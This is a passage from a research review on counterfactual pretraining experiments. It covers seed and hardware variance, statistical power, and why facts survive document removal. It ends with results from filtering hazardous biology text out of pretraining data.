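| Natural Questions | 3,610 | 16.4% | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| MMLU, multiple choice | 14,042 | 25.9% | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| MMLU, cloze | 14,042 | 37.5% | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1,165 | 39.7% | 0.80 | 1.43 |
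| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 78.8% | 2.15 | 4.09 |

Changing the seed moves the score by about half a point with thousands of questions and by about 2 points with 100. A new seed flips the answers to individual questions, and the flips average out less when there are fewer questions. The cloze version of MMLU was also less noisy than the multiple-choice version, on which these models were still close to guessing.

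Smaller models may vary more. A later part of *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) reports swings of 2 to 4 points from random initialization or data order in models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) found standard deviations of 0.4 to 0.6 points for an average of several benchmarks at 1.34 billion parameters, and less than 0.1 at 3.33 billion. These standard deviations each come from only three runs, so they are very rough. In the same study, changing which documents a random selection method picked affected the scores about as much as changing the training seed. An experiment that replaces removed documents with randomly chosen ones has this extra source of chance.

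Two runs with similar overall scores can still give different answers to many of the questions. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. They measured how far the answers from two seeds agreed on two science benchmarks, using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. By the end of training, kappa was only about 0.5, although accuracy was generally consistent across seeds.

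Suppose two models each answer 60% of factual questions correctly, and their agreement on which ones they get right has a kappa of 0.5. One model would be right and the other wrong on 24% of the questions, and the second model would miss one in five of the questions the first got right. If a researcher picks facts that the baseline model knows, any new model will probably miss some of them, whatever corpus it was trained on.

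Rare facts probably vary the most between runs. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared five seeds at each of the same five model sizes. The models' predictions agreed well across seeds on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the". They differed much more on rare tokens and on nouns, verbs and adjectives, which carry most factual content. On infrequent tokens, the predictions were further apart at the end of training than at the start. Larger models became more alike late in training, but the smallest never did.

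Some runs also go badly wrong. Two of van der Wal and colleagues' ten runs with 410 million parameters had spikes in the loss and ended with unusually low accuracy. At that rate, an experiment with one baseline and one counterfactual model would have more than a one-in-three chance of including at least one such run. If the bad run were the counterfactual model, removing the documents would seem to have had a large effect, although control questions would probably reveal the problem.

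### The hardware

Two runs with the same seed can still differ. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A graphics processor (GPU) divides each sum among thousands of threads, and their order can change between runs. In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024), training a small network 1,000 times with such operations produced 1,000 different sets of weights. According to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), different types of GPU also divide the work differently, so the same training can produce models with similar accuracy but very different predictions.

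These rounding errors are tiny, but training amplifies them. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) compared sources of randomness in 300-million-parameter models, using five runs for each. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent and added up, changing both would have given about 0.0105. Five runs are too few to measure a spread precisely, but the pattern fits earlier findings that a small disturbance can cause most of the variation.

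Nadkarni and colleagues ran an unchanged stretch of OLMo 2's training three times for each model size. The standard deviation of the scores on three sets of exam-style questions ranged from 0.8 to 4.9 points. They attributed the differences between runs to splitting the work across GPUs.

Those repeats also show that testing only facts the baseline model knows inflates its score. Nadkarni and colleagues tested only questions that the original run had just learned to answer, so it scored 100% by construction. The repeat runs averaged between 78% and 90%, with no documents replaced. A researcher who compared a counterfactual model with the original run would therefore have wrongly attributed 10 to 22 points of the drop to the missing documents. Nadkarni and colleagues avoided this error by comparing with the repeat runs.

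### Combining the sources

If researchers train R models on a corpus and ask each one the same n questions, the variance of the average score (the square of its standard error) is approximately

SE² = σ²_seed / R + σ²_question / n

Here σ_seed is the standard deviation across seeds, and σ²_question is at most p(1 − p). More runs reduce only the first term, so reducing the second requires more questions. A spread measured on one fixed set of questions, as in the table above, already includes some question noise, so adding the two terms slightly overstates the total.

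Sellam and colleagues' Multi-Bootstrap method handles both sources without this formula. It randomly samples the trained models and the questions, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the difference between the two conditions. It does this 1,000 times. The share of draws in which the difference has the wrong sign is the p-value, a measure of how easily chance could explain the result.

They used it to compare two ways of reducing gender bias in BERT, with 25 models for each and a test covering 60 occupations. Resampling only the models gave a p-value of 0.005, which looks like strong evidence. Resampling only the occupations gave 0.053, and resampling both gave 0.132, which is not significant. A withholding experiment that reports only one of these sources of error can overstate the evidence in the same way.

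Researchers can also pair runs by seed, giving the baseline and counterfactual models the same initial weights. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) gives an example with three seeds. The baseline's average score was 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, while the gain from the extra training under study was 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. The gain varied less than the baseline, so pairing seems to have removed some noise. But on a grammar test in the same study, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points. Because rounding errors alone can make two runs with the same seed diverge, pairing by seed is much less reliable than pairing by question.

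### How many runs does an experiment need?

Statistical power depends on the size of the drop compared with the spread between runs. For an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of δ points at the 5% significance level, the number of runs per condition is

R = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ² ≈ 15.7 × σ² / δ²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The factor of 2 is there because both the baseline and the counterfactual scores vary.

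If the standard deviation across seeds is 3 points and the expected drop is 5 points, the number of runs per condition, R, is 15.7 × 9 / 25, or 5.7, so the experiment needs about six. The formula assumes that researchers already know the standard deviation. If they have to estimate it from the same runs, they need seven per condition. Training six baseline and six counterfactual models with 6.9 billion parameters each, the size O'Brien and colleagues used, would take about 188,000 GPU-hours.

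| Standard deviation across seeds | 1-point drop | 2-point drop | 5-point drop | 10-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 point | 16 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 points | 142 | 36 | 6 | 2 |

The entries of 1 and 2 are useful only to someone who knows the spread from elsewhere, since the spread can't be estimated from one run.

*ReScraper* (2026) compared two versions of a web corpus with enough runs to distinguish the difference from chance. It trained models with 400 million parameters, using five seeds for each version. The average benchmark scores were 0.154 and 0.142, and the standard deviations were just under 0.004, less than a third of the gap. The worst run on the better corpus also beat the best run on the other.

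The number of runs needed grows with the square of the spread, so halving the spread cuts the number of runs to a quarter. A less noisy probe can therefore save a lot of compute. Madaan and colleagues recommend using the probability a model gives to an answer instead of counting right answers. On ARC-Challenge, the average score was 46 times its standard deviation for accuracy and 382 times for probability.

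That comparison exaggerates probability's advantage, because a model that knows nothing would still have an average probability of about 0.25. Dividing the rise above guessing by the spread gives about 17 for accuracy and 26 for probability. On the cloze version of MMLU, accuracy has the higher ratio, roughly 100 versus 50. Researchers should therefore use this ratio to compare probes.

### How uncertain is a 33% reduction?

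Noise affects a relative reduction more than it affects the drop in points. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that filtering text about weapons out of the corpus lowered accuracy on a test of hazardous knowledge from 33.7 ± 0.4% to 30.8 ± 0.4%, a drop of 2.9 points. Guessing scores 25%, so the baseline was 8.7 points above guessing. The relative reduction in accuracy above guessing is therefore 2.9 / 8.7, or 33%.

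Chen and colleagues do not say what the ± means, so the table gives a 95% interval for the relative reduction under each of three possible meanings. Each interval is calculated as if the errors in the two scores were independent.

| Meaning of ± 0.4 | 95% interval for the relative reduction |
|---|---|
| A 95% interval | 28% to 39% |
| One standard error | 22% to 44% |
| One standard error, with an extra seed spread of 0.57 points | 12% to 51% |

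The last row is based on the assumption that ± 0.4 excludes variation between training runs, and uses the spread that Madaan and colleagues found for multiple-choice MMLU. Filtering reduces the score under all three readings, but the reduction could be anywhere from an eighth to a half.

The percentage reduction also depends on the assumed guessing level. If test-taking shortcuts let a model with no hazardous knowledge score 28%, the same 2.9-point drop would be a 51% reduction. Researchers should report the drop in points alongside the percentage because it doesn't depend on this assumption.

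### When a difference is not significant

A result of "no significant difference" can mean that the effect is tiny or that the experiment was too small to detect it. In withholding experiments, this ambiguity can lead researchers to opposite mistakes. They may conclude that the knowledge is intact because the counterfactual model scores about as well as the baseline, or that it is gone because the model scores about as well as guessing.

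Suppose a counterfactual model gets 32 of 100 four-choice questions right. This is not significantly different from the 25% expected from guessing. But the 95% interval runs from 23% to 41%, so the model could have no residual knowledge, or enough to raise its accuracy as much as 16 points above chance.

An interval for the difference between two runs is more useful than a verdict on whether the difference is chance. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026), a comparison of training methods, tested a change that helped with some seeds and hurt with others. It reports that the intervals rule out an improvement in the loss of more than 0.0049 at one training length and 0.0003 at another. Readers can then decide whether a smaller effect would matter.

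An equivalence test makes this decision part of the design. Researchers first choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They then run two one-sided tests, one for whether the true difference is above minus the margin and one for whether it is below plus the margin. If both succeed, they can conclude that the difference is smaller than the margin. This is the same as checking that a 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between those two limits. With too little data, an equivalence test fails to show that the difference is small, which is a safer error than an ordinary test's tendency to find no difference.

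Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They then used an equivalence test to check what the filtering had left intact. On 3,000 non-viral proteins, the loss changed by at most 0.008, which was statistically equivalent to zero within the test's margin of 0.02. The test covers variation between proteins, not between training runs, so another pair of models could differ by more.

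The same study shows that sorting results into significant and not significant can be misleading. On one family of viruses, filtering lowered the models' score by 0.342, with an interval from −0.481 to −0.203. On another, filtering lowered the score by 0.294, but that estimate came from three experiments instead of six, and the interval ran from −0.614 to +0.025. The second result isn't significant, although the estimated effects are nearly the same size.

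To show that knowledge is gone, a test must show that the model scores less than the margin above guessing. With a margin of 3 points on four-way questions, this takes at least 564 questions if the model scores exactly 25%. A bin of 100 questions is too small, but the 868 robust WMDP-Bio questions could be enough if the model scores very close to 25%.

### What can one pair of models show?

Most large experiments have only one run per condition. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* reports that independent repeats with different seeds are uncommon in comparisons at its scale, and cites studies of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters that used a single run per method.

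One pair of runs can still provide good evidence of a large effect on a large group of facts, if researchers have an estimate of the seed spread from another source. The pair has an 80% chance of detecting a drop about four times the spread, which is 12 points if the spread is 3 points and 2.4 points if it is 0.6.

Researchers can roughly estimate the spread between runs without training more models by measuring how much scores vary across the last saved states of a single run. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained twenty 1-billion-parameter models, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks that varied more between these runs also varied more between the last saved states within a single run, with an R² of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order. On ARC-Challenge, accuracy stayed within a range of 1.7 points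 over the last 30 saved states. This method identifies noisy benchmarks, but it can't predict that a run will go wrong, as two of van der Wal and colleagues' runs did. Averaging each run's scores over its last few saved states also reduces the noise in a comparison between runs.

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) used another shortcut, repeating only the last 10% of a 1.6-billion-parameter model's training with three different sets of documents. MMLU scores ranged from 36.1% to 36.3%, and scores on an easier science test from 73.8% to 75.1%. Fully separate runs would probably vary more, since these three shared the first 90% of their training.

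A random-removal control also gives some idea of how much scores vary by chance. Oji and colleagues' control scored within 0.6 points of their full-corpus model. One control run is a poor estimate of the spread, but the variation between runs would have to be far larger than that to explain their 14-point drop.

Comparing one pair of models shows almost nothing about a single fact, because a new seed could easily flip the answer. Even if withholding the documents cut the chance that a new model knows the fact from 90% to 40%, researchers would need about 11 runs per condition for an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

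## What happens to single facts, and why do some survive?

When researchers pretrain a new model without the documents that mention a fact, it usually answers questions about that fact less accurately than the original model, but often still answers correctly. Changing the random seed can change the answer to any one question, so the experiments average over dozens or hundreds of facts. Some accuracy can survive because the search missed documents, because the model inferred the fact from other text, or because it guessed correctly.

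### Replacing documents in OLMo 2's training

Nadkarni and colleagues took their facts from ParaRel, a collection of Wikidata facts written as sentences to complete, such as "The capital city of Greece is". They chose facts that OLMo 2 had just learned, meaning that the model had got them wrong at every earlier checkpoint, got them right at the current one, and kept getting them right until step 10,000 (for the 1-billion-parameter model) or step 30,000 (for the 7-billion-parameter model). They then went back one checkpoint, replaced some of the documents in the stretch of training that followed, and repeated that stretch.

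They tried a narrow replacement, which covered documents that named both the subject and the object of a target fact, and a wide one, which covered documents that named either.

| Model and training steps | Target facts | Documents replaced, narrow (share of tokens) | Documents replaced, wide (share of tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, 1,500–2,000 | 121 | 2.9% (6.1%) | 24.0% (37.3%) |
| 1 billion, 2,500–3,000 | 367 | 4.7% (8.5%) | 35.0% (50.4%) |
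| 7 billion, 2,000–2,150 | 272 | 2.2% (4.7%) | 43.7% (53.4%) |
| 7 billion, 3,000–3,150 | 62 | 0.5% (1.0%) | 17.3% (28.2%) |

After the narrow replacement, accuracy on the target facts stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above the majority baseline (always giving the relation's most common answer). The wide replacement removed the learning completely in all four stretches.

The documents that kept accuracy up after the narrow replacement therefore named only one of the two things. Some may have stated the fact in other words, since the search matched exact strings and would not count a page that calls Paris "the French capital" as naming France. Others may have taught the model something about France or Paris from which the answer followed. The wide replacement removes both kinds of documents, so it cannot separate their effects.

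Nadkarni and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. They took documents that named both the subject and the object of facts the model would learn one stretch later, and moved those documents into the current stretch, where they made up 1.3% to 9.9% of the total. Accuracy on those facts rose well above the majority baseline, but not to the 100% that the original run reached one stretch later. Such documents speed up learning, but they were not enough for every fact.

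### Exam questions

Many exam questions do not link one named thing to another, so a name search cannot find their documents. For three sets of multiple-choice questions, Nadkarni and colleagues ranked documents with BM25 and with a dense retriever, using each question and its right answer as the query. They replaced the top 1,000 documents for each question the model had just learned to answer. The table shows average accuracy over three runs. "Unchanged" means they repeated the stretch of training with its original documents.

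| Model | Questions | Unchanged | BM25 documents replaced | Dense-retrieval documents replaced | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | SciQ | 89.8% | 48.3% | 59.4% | 25.0% |
| 1 billion | OpenBookQA | 88.7% | 70.2% | 78.0% | 27.6% |
| 1 billion | MMLU | 89.8% | 76.0% | 86.0% | 26.9% |
| 7 billion | SciQ | 80.6% | 50.6% | 55.0% | 25.0% |
| 7 billion | OpenBookQA | 78.0% | 65.3% | 70.0% | 27.6% |
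| 7 billion | MMLU | 84.8% | 46.8% | 57.1% | 26.9% |

Replacing BM25's documents removed 22% to 66% of the accuracy above the majority baseline, and replacing the dense retriever's documents removed 6% to 48%. The OpenBookQA results are the least certain because they come from about 50 questions per model.

BM25 caused the larger drop in all six comparisons, both because it found better documents and because its documents were longer. For SciQ and the smaller model, BM25's documents held 18.9% of the tokens in the stretch and the dense retriever's held 10.3%, although both methods picked 1,000 documents per question. Comparing the two searches with equal numbers of tokens would be fairer.

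Nadkarni and colleagues asked GPT-5, an OpenAI model, to assess the top 20 documents that the searches returned for each question. Its assessments give only rough figures, because it agreed only moderately with a human reader (a kappa of 0.54). Depending on the question set and the search method, between 9.8% and 61.3% of these documents contained enough information to answer the question, and between 39.8% and 91.8% were at least on a related topic. Many of the replaced documents therefore did not state the answer, yet the models still lost much of their accuracy when the documents were replaced.

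### Removing the examples that attribution methods pick

Gradient-based attribution can find influential documents that share few words with the question. Two studies removed such documents and retrained, but both used fine-tuning, which trains a pretrained model further on a smaller dataset.

Jiao and colleagues planted false answers so that they knew what to trace. They chose 20 answers, such as "Italy", and replaced each with a wrong one, such as "Canada", in half of its training examples. The training set had 5,473 examples, including 3,000 unrelated facts. The fine-tuned models then gave some of the false answers to held-out questions too. For instance, a model asked where Pietro Ferrero died answered Canada instead of Italy.

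Jiao and colleagues kept the held-out questions on which a model gave the planted answer in all five attempts. They removed the ten examples that each attribution method ranked highest for each answer, fine-tuned again, and counted how often the model still gave the planted answer.

| Method used to pick the examples | Pythia, 1 billion | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
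| BM25 | 17.9% | 22.2% | 27.3% |
| Similarity of the model's representations | 13.3% | 28.3% | 20.2% |
| Similarity of gradients | 12.7% | 10.2% | 1.0% |

Jiao and colleagues chose the questions in a way that made all the rates start at 100%. They report no model fine-tuned again on the complete data, so part of each drop may be variation between runs. This matters most for the two small models, which gave the planted answer to only 9.1% and 13.6% of all held-out questions. The differences between methods are more informative, and gradient similarity beat BM25 for all three models.

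Yu and colleagues did retrain a model with nothing removed. They fine-tuned a 300-million-parameter model on about 1.56 million examples from Wikipedia abstracts, which were already annotated with the facts they state. They picked 50 facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards, with 11,522 supporting examples in total. They then removed that many examples, chosen in different ways, and retrained. Models retrained with nothing removed answered 86% of the 50 questions correctly on average, and the table shows drops from that level in percentage points.

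| How the removed examples were chosen | Share of the supporting examples removed | Drop on the 50 facts | Drop on other facts with the same relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing annotations | 100% | 9 | 1.1 |
| BM25 | 76% | 15 | 2.4 |
| TRAK, log-odds version | 24% | 40 | 11.7 |
| EK-FAC, log-odds version, top tokens | 28% | 46 | 13.9 |

Removing every example that stated one of the facts lowered performance by only 9 points, with a standard error of 3. Removing the examples that EK-FAC picked lowered it five times as much, though they included barely a quarter of the supporting examples. Yu and colleagues note that the attribution methods also pick examples that teach the usual form of answers to a type of question, which would explain why performance also fell on other facts with the same relations. Performance on facts with different relations changed by at most 4 points.

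The pretrained model may also have contained some information about these facts before fine-tuning, even though its first answer was wrong. A model trained from scratch starts without that information, but researchers have rarely used from-scratch training to test particular facts. In one such test, by Sindlinger and colleagues, deleting the supporting sentences lowered accuracy by only 3 to 4 points.

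### Retraining without a Wikipedia article

Ghosal and colleagues mainly wanted to build a language model that can forget a source on request, and they checked it by retraining to see what a model loses when one article is missing. In each layer of their 1-billion-parameter model, 500 neurons are active for all text. Another 8,000 form a shared pool, and each article uses its own random set of 100 from it. The model tends to store a fact that appears in one article in that article's 100 neurons, because few other articles change them. It tends to store facts that many articles repeat in the common 500. Switching off an article's neurons should therefore have the same effect as retraining without the article.

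They trained the model on about six million Wikipedia articles, for seven passes and roughly 32 billion tokens. They turned factual sentences from the articles into fill-in-the-blank questions with plausible wrong answers, and scored them with the truth ratio. Then they sorted the facts into three groups:

- Shared facts appear in more than one article.
- Unique facts appear in one article, and a model retrained without it gets them wrong (a truth ratio below 1).
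- Inferred facts also appear in one article, but the retrained model still gets them right (a truth ratio above 1).

Switching off an article's neurons made the model lose the facts unique to that article but keep the inferred and shared ones, as the retrained model did. Unlearning the article with gradient methods damaged shared facts about as fast as facts specific to the article.

Ghosal and colleagues used the retrained model to separate unique facts from inferred ones, so its scores on those two groups follow from how the groups were defined. The switched-off model is better evidence because it was not used to sort the facts, yet its results divided them in the same way. This suggests that a fact's survival is not just an accident of one retraining run.

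The label "inferred" is less certain. To decide whether a fact appeared in several articles, Ghosal and colleagues used software that compares sentences by meaning. The software could have missed an article that worded the fact very differently, and the retrained model would then have learned the fact from that article instead of inferring it. Some facts labeled "inferred" may also be lucky guesses. The experiment shows that some facts survive the loss of the only article known to state them, but it doesn't show how they survive.

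### Missed and earlier documents

The simplest explanation for why some facts survive is that the search missed documents containing them, and several results fit this. Nadkarni and colleagues' search depended on exact names, so it could miss documents that used other names. Liu and colleagues found missed near-duplicates of every surviving passage they checked. The narrower filter in the SIFT study probably missed facts that were spread across two sentences.

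However, accuracy changed very little when Nadkarni and colleagues replaced 2,000 documents per exam question instead of 1,000. If the surviving accuracy had come mainly from documents just below the first cutoff, replacing the extra 1,000 should have lowered it further. The remaining support must have been much further down the ranking, or in documents that the search could not connect with the question.

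The effect of a missed document may also depend on its source. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reviews experiments in which models learned more from sources that the rest of their training data confirmed than from sources it contradicted. So a model might learn a fact better from one missed encyclopedia page than from several missed forum posts.

When an experiment starts from a checkpoint, documents from before that checkpoint can also explain why a fact survives. Nadkarni and colleagues' target facts limit this problem, because the model had got each of them wrong at all earlier checkpoints, so the earlier documents had not been enough to teach it the answer. But those documents could have brought the right answer close to being the model's top choice, so that a little indirect evidence or general improvement was enough for the model to get it right. Chang and colleagues found that models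 accumulate facts in this way, through many small gains.

Earlier documents cannot explain survival in a model trained from scratch. The inferred Wikipedia facts must have come from other articles or from guessing.

### Inference from related facts

A withheld fact can still follow from facts left in the corpus. Suppose a corpus states that Anna is Ben's mother and that Clara is Ben's full sister. Withholding every document that says Anna is Clara's mother still leaves the evidence for it. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) therefore counts a fact as deeply unlearned only if it can't be deduced through any chain of logical rules from the facts the model still holds, and otherwise calls the unlearning superficial.

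Strict rules cover only some of the ways in which facts support one another. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, give the example of a model that has forgotten that Mount Fuji is a volcano but still knows that it has a crater at the summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. To find such support, they start from the subject of the forgotten fact and ask the model about neighbouring facts from Wikidata, with the options Yes, No and Unknown. They keep a fact if the model says Yes and its uncertainty is low enough. They measure uncertainty as the entropy

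H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over the probabilities of the three options, and the limit is 1. A model that gives Yes a probability of 0.9 and the others 0.05 each has an entropy of 0.57, so they keep the fact. At 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the entropy is 1.37, and they drop it. They repeat the procedure from each new fact for a few steps. Finally, a strong language model reads all the kept facts and judges whether the forgotten one follows.

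By this test, unlearning methods removed less than standard tests had suggested, and even facts the model held only weakly helped to reconstruct the target. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports similar leaks in tests of six unlearning methods on three models. Questions that needed several steps of reasoning sometimes recovered a fact more easily than direct questions did.

These studies are limited evidence about retrained models. An unlearned model was trained on the forgotten fact and may still store it, so when the fact leaks, the model could be recalling it instead of inferring it. In the test by Wei, Niu and colleagues, a separate, stronger model does the reasoning, so a fact can count as easy to infer from the tested model's knowledge even if that model never infers it.

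Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether models make such inferences themselves, working out a censored fact from hints scattered through their training data. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between known cities and five unknown ones. The unknown cities were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, which appeared only under code names such as "City 50337". Every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres from the unknown one, so the model could not find the answer by picking a near neighbour. The researchers also added noise to the distances so that they would not match figures the model had memorised in pretraining.

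After about 5,000 examples per place, they asked the model kinds of questions it had not trained on, such as which country City 50337 is in or what people commonly eat there. Across ten fine-tuned models, performance was consistently better than a baseline that allowed for guessing. Other models worked out a coin's bias from single flips, or wrote down a function after training only on input-output pairs.

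The inference seems to have happened during training. When Treutlein and colleagues instead put up to 200 of the same examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 did much worse and essentially failed on the city task. If the model could not combine the examples while reading them, it is unlikely to have done so by recalling them when asked the question.

Later work has found the same ability in other forms. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes models that were trained on many risky choices and then described themselves as risky. It also reviews an earlier experiment in which a model was fine-tuned on statements that a fictional chatbot speaks German, and then answered in German when prompted as that chatbot.

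These results make it plausible that a counterfactual model could infer a withheld fact, but they do not show how often this happens in pretraining. Treutlein and colleagues gave their models thousands of hints about each place, all of the same kind. The models also already knew the map of the world, so they only had to attach a new name to a familiar city. An ordinary corpus probably contains fewer and more varied hints about most facts. The ability was also unreliable. GPT-3.5 failed to learn some of the functions, and GPT-4 did better on all four tasks given to both models.

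### Guessing from names and types

Some questions reveal part of their answer. Of the twelve example facts that Nadkarni and colleagues print from ParaRel, two contain the answer in the subject's name: the Ferrari 365 is a product of Ferrari, and Colchester owns Colchester Community Stadium. A model can complete these sentences without having seen a document about either subject. Other names are a strong hint, as when the question asks for the nationality of Marc Lavoie, who is Canadian.

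Guessing of this kind should survive any replacement of documents about the subject. The wide replacement brought accuracy down to the majority baseline, but this does not rule out guessing as an explanation for what survived the narrow one, because the wide replacement also removed documents that named the object. For a question about Canada, it removed every document in the stretch that mentioned Canada, including those that could have taught the model which surnames are common there.

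Yu and colleagues' retraining test gives better evidence. The examples selected with EK-FAC affected the target facts by 46 points and other facts with the same relations by 13.9 points. Part of a model's accuracy on a fact therefore seems to depend on text that shows what answers to that type of question look like. A search for documents that state the fact would leave that text in the corpus. The SIFT study by Oji and colleagues also found signs of guessing, since scores on Persian-related facts fell sharply when the wrong answers came from the same region.

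### Telling the causes apart

Guessing is the easiest cause to test because it takes no new training. Treutlein and colleagues' baseline can be adapted for this purpose. They scored the right answer not only for its own question but also for other questions of the same type, to see how often a model would give it anyway. For a withheld fact, the same comparison is

excess = P(answer | question about the subject) − average of P(answer | same question about other subjects)

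Suppose a counterfactual model gives "Florence" a probability of 0.12 as Dante's birthplace. If it gives Florence an average probability of 0.03 for poets from all countries, the excess is 0.09, and the model seems to have learned something about Dante. If the average for other medieval Italian poets is 0.10, the excess is 0.02, and most of the 0.12 comes from having learned that Dante was a medieval Italian poet. Researchers have to decide in advance whether that counts as residual knowledge of his birthplace, since the choice of comparison group determines the result.

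To look for missed documents, researchers can search the remaining corpus again with a different method. Gradient scores from the counterfactual model are useful because they rank the documents that this model could have learned from. A person or a language model then reads the top documents for each surviving fact. If these documents state the fact, the first search missed them. If they state only related facts, it is more likely that the model inferred the fact. Neither explanation is certain until a new model trained without those documents loses the fact.

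Showing that facts survive through inference takes more work. Researchers could use Wei, Niu and colleagues' procedure to list related facts that the counterfactual model knows and that together imply the withheld one. If inference explains survival, facts with such a chain should survive more often than facts without one. Researchers could then withhold the documents behind one link of each chain and train again. To choose the links, they could adapt an unlearning method from *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026), which treats the related facts as a network and finds a minimum cut, the set of links with the lowest total weight whose removal breaks every path to the target. A control model should lose the same amount of other text about the same subject, because the wide replacement in OLMo 2 could not separate the effect of losing links from the effect of having less text about the subject.

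Invented facts avoid much of this difficulty because the researchers write every document that states them. They could plant some facts in isolation and others alongside related facts that imply them, then withhold every direct statement of both kinds. If only the implied facts survive, the model inferred them. If the isolated facts also survive, the model must be guessing, since the researchers can't have missed a document that states them. Planted facts have less surrounding text than real ones, so the test would probably understate how much inference happens with real facts.

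A fact can also survive for more than one reason. If a model can both infer a fact and read it in a missed document, it will keep the fact when researchers remove either source alone, and both tests will wrongly suggest that the removed source did not matter. To detect this, researchers need four versions of the corpus. All four lack the original withheld set, but one also lacks the missed documents, one also lacks the related facts, and one lacks both. Detecting a 5-point drop can take six runs per version, which would bring the total to 24 models.

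## What did training without hazardous biology text show?

Models pretrained without hazardous biology text are clearly worse at answering questions about the subject, but the size of the drop depends heavily on the test. In *Deep Ignorance* (ICLR 2026), O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on filtered data did no better than guessing on a cloze test but kept at least half of the unfiltered baseline's margin above guessing on multiple-choice questions. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured a drop of only 2.9 points on a similar multiple-choice test.

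### The filter in *Deep Ignorance*

O'Brien and colleagues started with two sets of papers that Li and colleagues had assembled alongside WMDP: 24,453 on the subjects its biology questions cover and 66,360 on general biology. They used Llama 3.3, an openly available model from Meta, to pick out technical terms from 15,231 papers in the first set and then check that each term was relevant. They kept a term only if papers from the first set accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences. The final list had 6,178 terms, and they flagged any document that contained at least two of them.

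A word list cannot tell a research paper from a news story that uses the same words, so they also trained a classifier to review the flagged documents. They built it from ModernBERT, a small language model designed for tasks such as sorting text. Most web pages do not look like scientific papers, so they used a language model to rewrite papers as articles, lectures and exams, and to label about 75,000 web pages. The classifier rejected a document if any part had more than about a 1% predicted probability of belonging to the subject.

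On held-out labelled documents, the word list had 98% recall and 44% precision. That recall would be too low to remove a common fact, but it could remove a specialised one that appears in few documents. If a fact appears in only 20 documents and the filter catches each one independently with a probability of 98%, there is about a two-in-three chance that none of them remain. However, the recall on real web text is unknown because O'Brien and colleagues did not label a sample of the corpus.

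Many of the removed documents that the researchers read had nothing to do with hazardous biology. Even with the classifier's review, the filter removed a report on oil prices during the Covid-19 pandemic, an encyclopedia article about a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about making software harder to reverse-engineer. With a threshold of 50% instead of 1%, the two-stage filter removed only 0.94% of the web documents, compared with 8.42% for the word list alone. Most of the text that the word list removed was therefore probably harmless.

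### Training and scores

All the models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web pages, followed by a final phase of 50 billion tokens. Half of the final phase was web text, and the rest was mainly scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and instruction-following exercises. O'Brien and colleagues used more scientific text than is usual for this phase, and trained until the baseline could answer about half of the WMDP-Bio questions. If the baseline had learned less, there would have been less knowledge for the filter to prevent.

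The "strong" filter used the word list alone and removed 8.42% of documents from the first phase and 9.36% from the final phase. The "weak" filter was identical in the first phase, but in the final phase the classifier reviewed the flagged documents, which cut the share removed to 4.96%. In a third version, the classifier reviewed flagged documents in both phases.

| Test | Guessing | Baseline | Strong filter | Weak filter | Classifier in both phases |
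|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, 868 robust questions | 25% | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% | 35.3% |
| WMDP-Bio, 1,076 cloze questions | 25% | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% | 25.7% |
| MMLU (57 exam subjects) | 25% | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% | 43.9% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 50% | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% | 78.4% |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 25% | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% | 55.4% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | about 0% | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% | 51.8% |

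A fourth version, filtered with the classifier in the first phase and the word list alone in the second, scored 36.8% on the robust questions and 25.2% on the cloze questions. The four filtered models scored 6 to 9 points below the baseline on the robust questions and 10 to 12 points below it on the cloze questions. They are not independent repeats, because the published checkpoints suggest that pairs of them shared the same first phase, and there was only one baseline. But the drops are much larger than the differences of about half a point that Madaan and colleagues found between seeds on large tests.

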